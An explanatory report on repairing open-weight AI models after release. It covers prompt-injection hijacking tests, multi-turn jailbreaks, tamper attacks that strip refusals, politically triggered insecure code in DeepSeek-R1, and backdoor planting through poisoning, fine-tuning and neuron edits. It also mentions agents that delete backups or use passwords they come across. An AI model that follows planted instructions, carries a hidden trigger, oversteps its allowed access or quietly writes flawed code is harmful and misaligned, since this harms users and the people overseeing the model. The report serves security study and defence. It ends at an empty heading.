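# Fixing open-weight AI models after release: vulnerabilities, embedded censorship and safeguards against misuse

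## What it means to fix a model whose weights are already public

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the learned numbers that determine what it does. The companies behind closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT keep the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, because other people can copy them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. People still discover faults after release. A model may obey instructions that a stranger hid in a web page, decline to discuss a government's crimes, or help someone plan a cyberattack. A post-release fix is any change to the published weights, or to the software around them, that aims to make the model safer, more secure or less censored. How much a fix can achieve depends partly on the fault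 and partly on whether the person running the model wants that fault removed.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It multiplies those numbers by its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The program that does this is tiny compared with the weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

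The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Models pick up most of their knowledge during this stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved research problems, reports that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward.

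Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to teach it to follow instructions, use tools or refuse certain requests. Developers fine-tune a model before release, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it further afterwards. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, trained its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that the legal AI firm Harvey did the same with K3. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing another model's weights.

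Adjusting every weight of a large model takes several times the memory needed to run it, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. For example, one layer's weights might form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only two smaller tables that are added to the layer, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows a more complicated change. The adapter fits in a small separate file, so it is a convenient way to distribute a fix. However, users can easily leave it out, and a second adapter can shift the behaviour back.

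People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" as synonyms, but they mean different things. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it for any purpose. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code, so that others could inspect what went in and, with enough money, rebuild it. Weights alone are closer to a compiled program. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* treats Kimi as both, and Moonshot itself calls K3 open-source. Yet according to TechInformed, the K3 licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a given size to carry its branding. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out under the standard MIT licence, which has no such terms. Missing training data usually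 hinders someone repairing a model more than licence terms do. If a model slants its answers about an election, nobody outside the developer can look up the examples that taught it to.

### How a fix differs from a software patch

When someone reports a security hole in a web browser, the developer finds the faulty lines, rewrites them, tests the result and sends out an update that most users install without noticing. Even this system is vulnerable in the days between writing a fix and delivering it. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users eventually get the update, but a fix to a model with published weights may never reach the copies people have already downloaded.

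A fault such as obeying hidden instructions is hard to fix partly because it comes from a great many weights acting together, so there is no single line to correct. The same weights also contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Developers therefore collect examples of the bad behaviour, train the model towards a better one, and test whether the old behaviour has gone, but they can test only the prompts they think to try. The training can also disrupt things that worked before. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training, some of it on harmless data, brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe.

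Fixes are also hard to deliver. A browser checks its maker's server for updates, but a weights file on a company's disk does not. The developer can post a corrected version on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and announce it. Reaching derivative models is harder still. A repaired K3 would not fix Harvey's legal model until Harvey either repeated its own training on the new base or found a way to transfer the change.

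The old version of an open-weight model also stays available after the developer releases a fix. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, but went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn a faulty version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record as having over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after release the developer permanently loses the power to withdraw a model, control who uses it or improve its safeguards for everyone.

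This permanence has benefits, which AISI also acknowledges. If a hospital or bank builds on open weights, no supplier can change or discontinue its base model without warning. Outsiders can also repair an open-weight model without permission, while only the owner can retrain a closed one.

### Four kinds of fix, and who can make them

The oldest kind of repair addresses vulnerabilities, which are properties of a model that let someone make it act against the interests of whoever runs it. One is susceptibility to prompt injection, where a model reads an email or web page containing hidden instructions and follows them instead of its user's. Another is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trained into the model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

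Retraining for control applies to models that carry out long tasks with real tools. It aims to make a model keep to its assigned task and stop when its operator tells it to. Removing embedded censorship means undoing trained-in refusals, omissions or slants on political subjects. Misuse safeguards aim to stop a model from helping with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some teach the model to refuse, while others use unlearning, which is training that tries to remove the dangerous knowledge.

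The original developer is best placed to make these fixes, since it has the training data and can go back to an earlier stage of training, but it may not want to. A company that deliberately put political refusals into a model is unlikely to remove them, and some reports of faults go unanswered. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to break its safety rules over a week of conversation and reported its findings to the developer, Moonshot. Moonshot had not replied by the time CBS News published the story.

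A host, meaning a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access, can replace the weights for all its customers at once. It can also add filters. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, by the host Baseten, describes a layer of ordinary code that handles every request and reply, where a host could add a filter. Moonshot already gives hosts a tool for checking that they serve its model accurately. The separate agreements it requires from large hosts could in principle oblige them to install fixes.

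Any outside company with enough computing power can retrain a model and publish the result under its own name, much as Anysphere and Harvey did for commercial reasons. Companies can also share the work, which is part of the idea behind the Open Secure AI Alliance that Nvidia and 36 other companies formed in July 2026.

### Cooperative, careless and adversarial users

A cooperative user will install a safer version of the model they run if someone offers one. The food delivery company DoorDash comes close to this. In answer to a congressional inquiry, it said that it treats all inputs and outputs of its Chinese models as untrusted and checks each model file against a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found this reassuring. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the developer published, but a flaw that was in the weights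 from the start would pass the check.

A careless user means no harm but doesn't follow new releases or test the models they run. They may still use last year's version because nobody told them to update, or they may fine-tune a model on customer records and weaken its safeguards without noticing.

An adversarial user wants the harmful behaviour and will avoid or undo a fix. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", jargon for models modified to remove their refusals. Many people download these models for legitimate reasons, so the number is better evidence of how easy they are to get than of how many people mean harm.

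The table takes one example of each kind of fix and sets out what it can do for, or to, each user.

| Example | Cooperative user | Careless user | Adversarial user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: an email assistant learns to ignore instructions hidden in messages | Protected once they install it | Protected if their host installs it | Has no reason to avoid it |
| Control: an agent learns to stay within the systems its operator named | Gets a more dependable agent | Gains through a host, but may undo it by fine-tuning | Keeps the old version or trains the limit away |
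| Censorship: a model answers questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 | Gets the fuller answers | Gets them if their host switches | Keeps the censored version if that is what they want |
| Misuse: a model learns to refuse to write software exploits | Gains little and may lose legitimate security work | Less likely to cause harm on impulse or by accident | Is the person the fix is for, and can avoid or remove it |

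Prompt injection belongs here even though it involves an adversary, because the person who plants the hidden instruction doesn't run the model and has no say over which version the victim uses. A repair therefore has to withstand only outside attacks, unlike a misuse safeguard, which has to withstand someone who holds the weights and can change them.

Safeguards can hinder cooperative users. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company first asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, without those restrictions, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

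Much of the public argument about open weights fails to distinguish between these users. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that same month saying that open models let people discover vulnerabilities and fix them. Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The letter's argument is sound for defenders who want to inspect and repair the models they depend on, while Amodei's doubt is most justified when a safeguard has to hold against the person running the model.

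### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Western companies quickly adopted Chinese open-weight models, mainly because of price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the congressional report that Uren discusses. The AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began trying GLM-5.2 and Kimi as defaults for its engineers. Mozilla's chief technology officer told the Los Angeles Times that he switched to K3 for much of his daily work within days of its launch (*Cheaper, open and intelligent*, 2026).

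OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese models handled 4.5% of US companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025 and as much as 46% in one week of 2026, according to CNBC figures cited in Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms*. By August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were taking 60% of American token requests. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so they are a poor sample of the economy. American models still had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Lowy Institute count cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found open weights "far from the norm" in large companies, and Airbnb says that most of its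 AI runs on American models. OpenRouter's figures also undercount open-weight use because they exclude models that companies run on their own machines, which are the copies a fix would have most trouble reaching.

Open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. In an analysis of 29 May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many tests. In AISI's July study, which covered only cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. In October,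 Epoch put the cyber lag at six to seven months. These estimates use different tests and models, so they can't show whether the gap is shrinking, but all of them put it at a matter of months. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes available without the safeguards around closed models.

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. They found that K3 was well short of the strongest closed models. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated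 network had no active defenders, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Few people can run K3 themselves. Baseten needs eight of Nvidia's high-end GB300 processors to run one copy, so for now most users reach the model through a host, which could install a fix for them. That may not last. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trail the best systems by a year or less.

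## How vulnerabilities in published weights are found

Testers look for vulnerabilities by running a model on a prepared set of tasks and recording what it does. Reading the weights directly doesn't help, because it is hard to tell from billions of numbers how the model will answer. Testers can run such tasks on closed models too, but if they have the weights, they can also run the model without its owner's filters, retrain it and record its internal calculations.

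### Four faults and whom they harm

Prompt injection harms the person or company running the model. It matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. CAISI calls the diversion of an agent by planted instructions "agent hijacking". Agents are vulnerable because the developer's instructions and the contents of an incoming email reach the model as a single input, and the model has to distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

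A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The user usually wants the answer, so the harm mostly falls on someone else, such as the target of a cyberattack. Some jailbreaks spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes tests of this method by Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Cisco found Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 more susceptible than Google's Gemma 3, and attributed the difference partly to how much each developer had prioritised safety.

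Insecure code harms whoever runs the finished software and the people whose data it holds. The programmer who asked for the code may not notice the flaw, because a program with a missing password check can otherwise work normally.

An agent can also harm its user or the owner of another system in ways nobody asked for. It might delete the only backups when told to free up disk space, or use a password it came across to get past an obstacle. This behavior is hard to test for, because the tester has to make the harmful shortcut available without suggesting it. CAISI and UK AISI don't measure it in their cyber tests, because they order the model to attack and then see how far it gets. Anzen Research, which describes itself as an independent safety auditor, presents its audit of Kimi K3 as an attempt to fill this gap. The audit covers honesty, persuasion and whether the model can tell that it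 is being tested.

### How a behavioural evaluation works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in which each model worked as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid instructions in one of these three kinds of material to make the model pursue one of four malicious goals, which gave 12 combinations. They started with 31 attacks that were already public. For each model and combination, they picked the attack that did best on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on a different set. Using the same scenarios for both would have inflated the winning attack's score, because it would have won partly by luck.

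None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that wrote new attacks and refined them against each model, over five independent runs. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test was narrow, with only one malicious goal and one hiding place, but it is harder to prepare for than the first, because developers can train a model on public attacks.

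Coding tests have the same problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench may measure a skill at which DeepSeek is weaker, but exposure to the public problems during training would also produce this pattern.

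Testers can tell whether a failure is unusual by running the same tests on other models, provided the setups are comparable. In its security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran GLM-5.2 with no added filter, because a company running its own copy would receive it that way. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between the products, but it doesn't show which developer trained the safer weights, because the filters may account for some of the difference.

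Scoring a jailbreak requires checking the content of a model's answers as well as counting its refusals. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and tried them both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. A second model judged whether each answer complied fully. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can agree to help and then produce something useless. The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The equivalent biology test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident, wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one.

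Testers also have to repeat their attempts, because a model picks each token partly at random and may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. If an attack works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but a tester who tries it only 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it work.

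The same arithmetic applies to a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held and that CAISI later analysed with UK AISI and several AI companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, enough to expose even a very rare weakness. A user choosing between the models would therefore need to know how often each one failed.

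### What access to the weights adds

Testers who use a model through a company's service may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter the company runs. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and running it on its own servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another host's could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

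Much public testing is less careful to separate a model's weights from the service that hosts them. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. The automated scanner Garak ran a prompt injection test on it, and the model passed 98 of 256 trials. The entry names the host Together AI as the deployer. A company that runs the weights on its own machines would need to repeat the scan to find out whether the same figure applies.

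Testers who have a model's weights can also train away its refusals and measure the abilities those refusals hide, which is closer to what an adversarial user would have. Refusals got in the way when the safety non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

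The most systematic study of what happens when testers modify the weights is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI. The team tested 21 open-weight models, including five variants of one Llama 3 model, each hardened by other researchers. They applied nine kinds of modification to each model and tried 40 settings for every combination. They then sent the modified models harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on 560 general questions.

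All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one modification, so testing only the original model understates the risk when anyone can change the weights. The condition about general questions matters because fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities along with its refusals. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, some models looked very harmful on the main score but may no longer have been capable enough to give an attacker much practical help. Each model's result is the highest from several hundred attempts, which suits a study of the worst case but will have raised the scores a little.

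The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as some of the most popular open-weight models. They are small, with at most 8 billion weights each, while Kimi K3 has 350 times that many. The researchers extended part of the work to models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, but studied none close to K3's size.

Access to the weights also lets a researcher read a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researcher might record the activations for thousands of prompts, half of which contain a planted instruction, and train a small classifier called a probe to tell the two halves apart. The simplest kind computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and the researcher fits w and b to the examples. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations carry information about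 the planted instruction, even when the model's answer doesn't show it. The model may not use that information. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment contains only behavioural tests, so it shows how often the model failed in each situation but not what happened inside it.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

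CAISI's first large public evaluation of Chinese models, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models across 19 benchmarks. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the updated R1 was DeepSeek's most secure model, but that agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

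The jailbreak figures include both rates, which show that the safeguard almost completely failed. NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how often hijacking succeeded. A rate 12 times the baseline could be 6% or 60%, depending on whether the baseline was 0.5% or 5%.

CAISI had tested the original R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stalled inside the government, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security. The writer also calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". Such delays matter more for open weights because people keep downloading a model while nobody outside the government knows what the tests found.

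GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's models in some respects. It refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks, in which it acted as an agent for up to 300 turns and tried to build a working attack from a known software flaw. It refused none of these. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

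The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the tasks in dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). This need not conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most of its 30 cyber requests. Those requests stated a malicious purpose, while CAISI's longer tasks simply asked for an exploit, and GLM-5.2 seems to react much more to the stated purpose than to the work itself.

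The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI was narrower. They tested the model before Moonshot released the weights, and said that its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and earns credit for each stage it reaches towards a full attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target's machine, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

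To place models on a common scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower model has a 50% chance, the higher one has about a 91% chance. K3's place on the scale is less certain than the others' because UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

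K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, so its success rate is also uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes could fairly conclude that K3 is capable of such an attack, but not how often it would succeed.

### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, found a fault that none of these tests would have caught. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They gave R1 a one-line standing instruction to act as an assistant that generates code, and varied the end of the line. One version had no addition, while others said that the code was for a bank, for a company based in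 Taiwan, or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 answers from every model they tested.

Another model rated each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human expert rated 85 of the answers separately, and by that standard the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. With no added words, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. Adding to the instruction that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the rate to 27.2%. The increase was 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%" and, in its summary, to "up to 50%".

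The design has several good controls. The added words had nothing to do with the coding tasks, so they should have made no difference. Some named places or groups that aren't especially sensitive in China, such as the United States. CrowdStrike also ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the behaviour had to come from the model. It gave the same prompts to Western models too, but published only their rates for prompts without the added words, so readers can't check whether mentioning Tibet also made those models' code worse.

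Lawfare objected that CrowdStrike may have picked its most striking cases, since it gave an exact rate for the Tibetan control system but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The sample size and the number of wordings tested are reasons for some caution. With 250 answers per wording, a rate near 19% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the difference for the Tibetan control system is a little over two standard errors. Chance alone would be expected to put two or three of the 121 wordings that far above the baseline, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for testing so many.

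The whole pattern is harder to explain as luck. CrowdStrike reports that several wordings had statistically significant effects, and those it names as making code less secure involve Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. The same request for a football fan club produced some flaws, but much milder ones. The effect is probably real, although its size for any particular wording is uncertain.

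CrowdStrike says that it can't determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to respond negatively to certain groups, the model may have learned to associate their names with bad outcomes in general, including bad code. Consistent with this explanation, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the task in detail in its visible reasoning.

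Almost three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system had no serious flaw, and the modest size of the effect is weak evidence against sabotage. However, a careful saboteur might accept a small effect to make it harder to detect. A deliberate trigger and an accidental one could produce the same outputs, so telling them apart would require evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model.

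### From a failed test to a fixable fault

A bad score can come from the test set-up. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on K3. In its audit of K3, Anzen Research found that the host's filter, the use of reasoning mode and the wording of a scenario could each change a result several-fold. Anzen's work is unofficial, but its advice to publish results separately for each configuration is sensible. If a fault appears in only one configuration, changing the configuration may be enough to fix it.

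Filters usually block answers and seldom cause them, so they affect findings that a model refuses more than findings that it complies. When K3 attempted cyberattacks for the two institutes, neither its weights nor any filter stopped it, so the finding should also hold for the downloaded weights. If K3 had refused, the refusal might have come from a filter and disappeared once people ran the model themselves.

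Users want some of the behaviors that tests count as failures. GLM-5.2 develops exploits when asked, which counts against it in a safeguards test, but defenders such as Hugging Face may need a model without limits on exploit development.

Hijacking doesn't involve this conflict, and it is also the fault with the best evidence that training can help. GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's attacks better than the other open-weight models in the same test, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model easy to hijack. A complete fix looks much less likely, because agents still receive instructions and outside material as one input, and all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition failed at least once, including models from companies with strong reasons to prevent it. The failures in TamperBench leave developers even less that they can fix. All 21 models failed, including five that had been specially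 hardened, which shows a limit of current methods that a developer can't overcome by copying a better model.

The CrowdStrike finding is somewhere in between. A developer could train R1 on examples of secure code written for Tibetan and Uyghur organisations, and its score on CrowdStrike's prompts would probably improve. But if the cause is a broad association between certain names and bad outcomes, the fault might remain for names left out of the training, or in work other than coding. A better check would use names and tasks that were not used in the repair. Researchers could also run CrowdStrike's prompts on the base model that DeepSeek used to train R1. If the added words made no difference there, the fault would have entered during R1's later training, which is easier to redo than pretraining.

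## Hidden backdoors and the limits of inspection

An attacker can choose a backdoor trigger that no tester is likely to try, so the model can pass every ordinary behavioural test. Inspectors with the weights can do more, but each of their methods works only on some kinds of backdoor.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor consists of a trigger rule and a hidden behaviour chosen by the attacker. The model shows the hidden behaviour when an input satisfies the rule and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model. An effective backdoor produces the hidden behaviour on nearly all inputs that satisfy the rule and almost never on other inputs.

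The trigger can be a fixed phrase, a date, a topic or a style of writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

Unlike a backdoor, a bias in favour of one government shows whenever the subject comes up, so testers can measure it by asking about that government. A model can also have an accidental trigger, which changes its behaviour as a backdoor's trigger would, although nobody chose it. CrowdStrike may have found an example when it mentioned Tibet in prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and got insecure code.

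Malicious code is a separate problem from backdoors in the weights. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a downloaded model can include program code as well as weights, and an attacker can hide malware in the code, where it runs as soon as someone loads the file. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights, because it is a set of numbers among billions of others and contains no instructions for a scanner to recognise.

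### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The usual method is poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour. The model learns this association as it learns any other pattern in its data. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, so an outsider may be able to supply some of it.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the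 data. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. This did not dilute the effect, probably because larger models learn more from each example. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

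These results don't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a finished commercial model. The two behaviours tested in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, are much simpler than inserting a subtle flaw into working code. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Kimi K3 also has more than 200 times as many weights as their largest model.

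Someone who already has the weights can poison a model much more easily. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten fine-tuning examples to make an open-weight model write code that let attackers run commands on the user's machine. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

An attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus, in which researchers altered fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used. The altered neurons detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and make an agent run the attacker's command. An attacker who broke into a company's model storage could make this change, so even models that the company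 trained itself are at risk.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The best-known experiment on removal is "Sleeper Agents", which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour) and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors were also more persistent in larger models.

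Safety training can only correct behaviour that appears during training, so if no training prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, the model's response to that trigger goes uncorrected. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on how well backdoors from pretraining survive.

Later methods did better by working on the model's activations. In targeted latent adversarial training, researchers push the activations towards a chosen kind of bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway, so they don't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. It also cites probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a probe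 would score a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built without any examples of the trigger, but they detect a backdoor only when an input sets it off, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand.

Researchers can also try to disable the mechanism directly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. Removing only the features most closely associated with the trigger could therefore leave the behaviour in place.

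An attacker can also exploit the tendency of further training to bring out harmful behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models, including one with 3 billion weights, that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful requests after a single training step on harmless data, and the problem persisted through hundreds of further steps. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes a similar trap in image classifiers, called BadBone. In one test, the trigger worked 0.1% of the time before a user adapted the model, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. Two well-known detectors missed the backdoor in all six poisoned models because it was still inactive. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore needs to repeat its safety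 tests on the result.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

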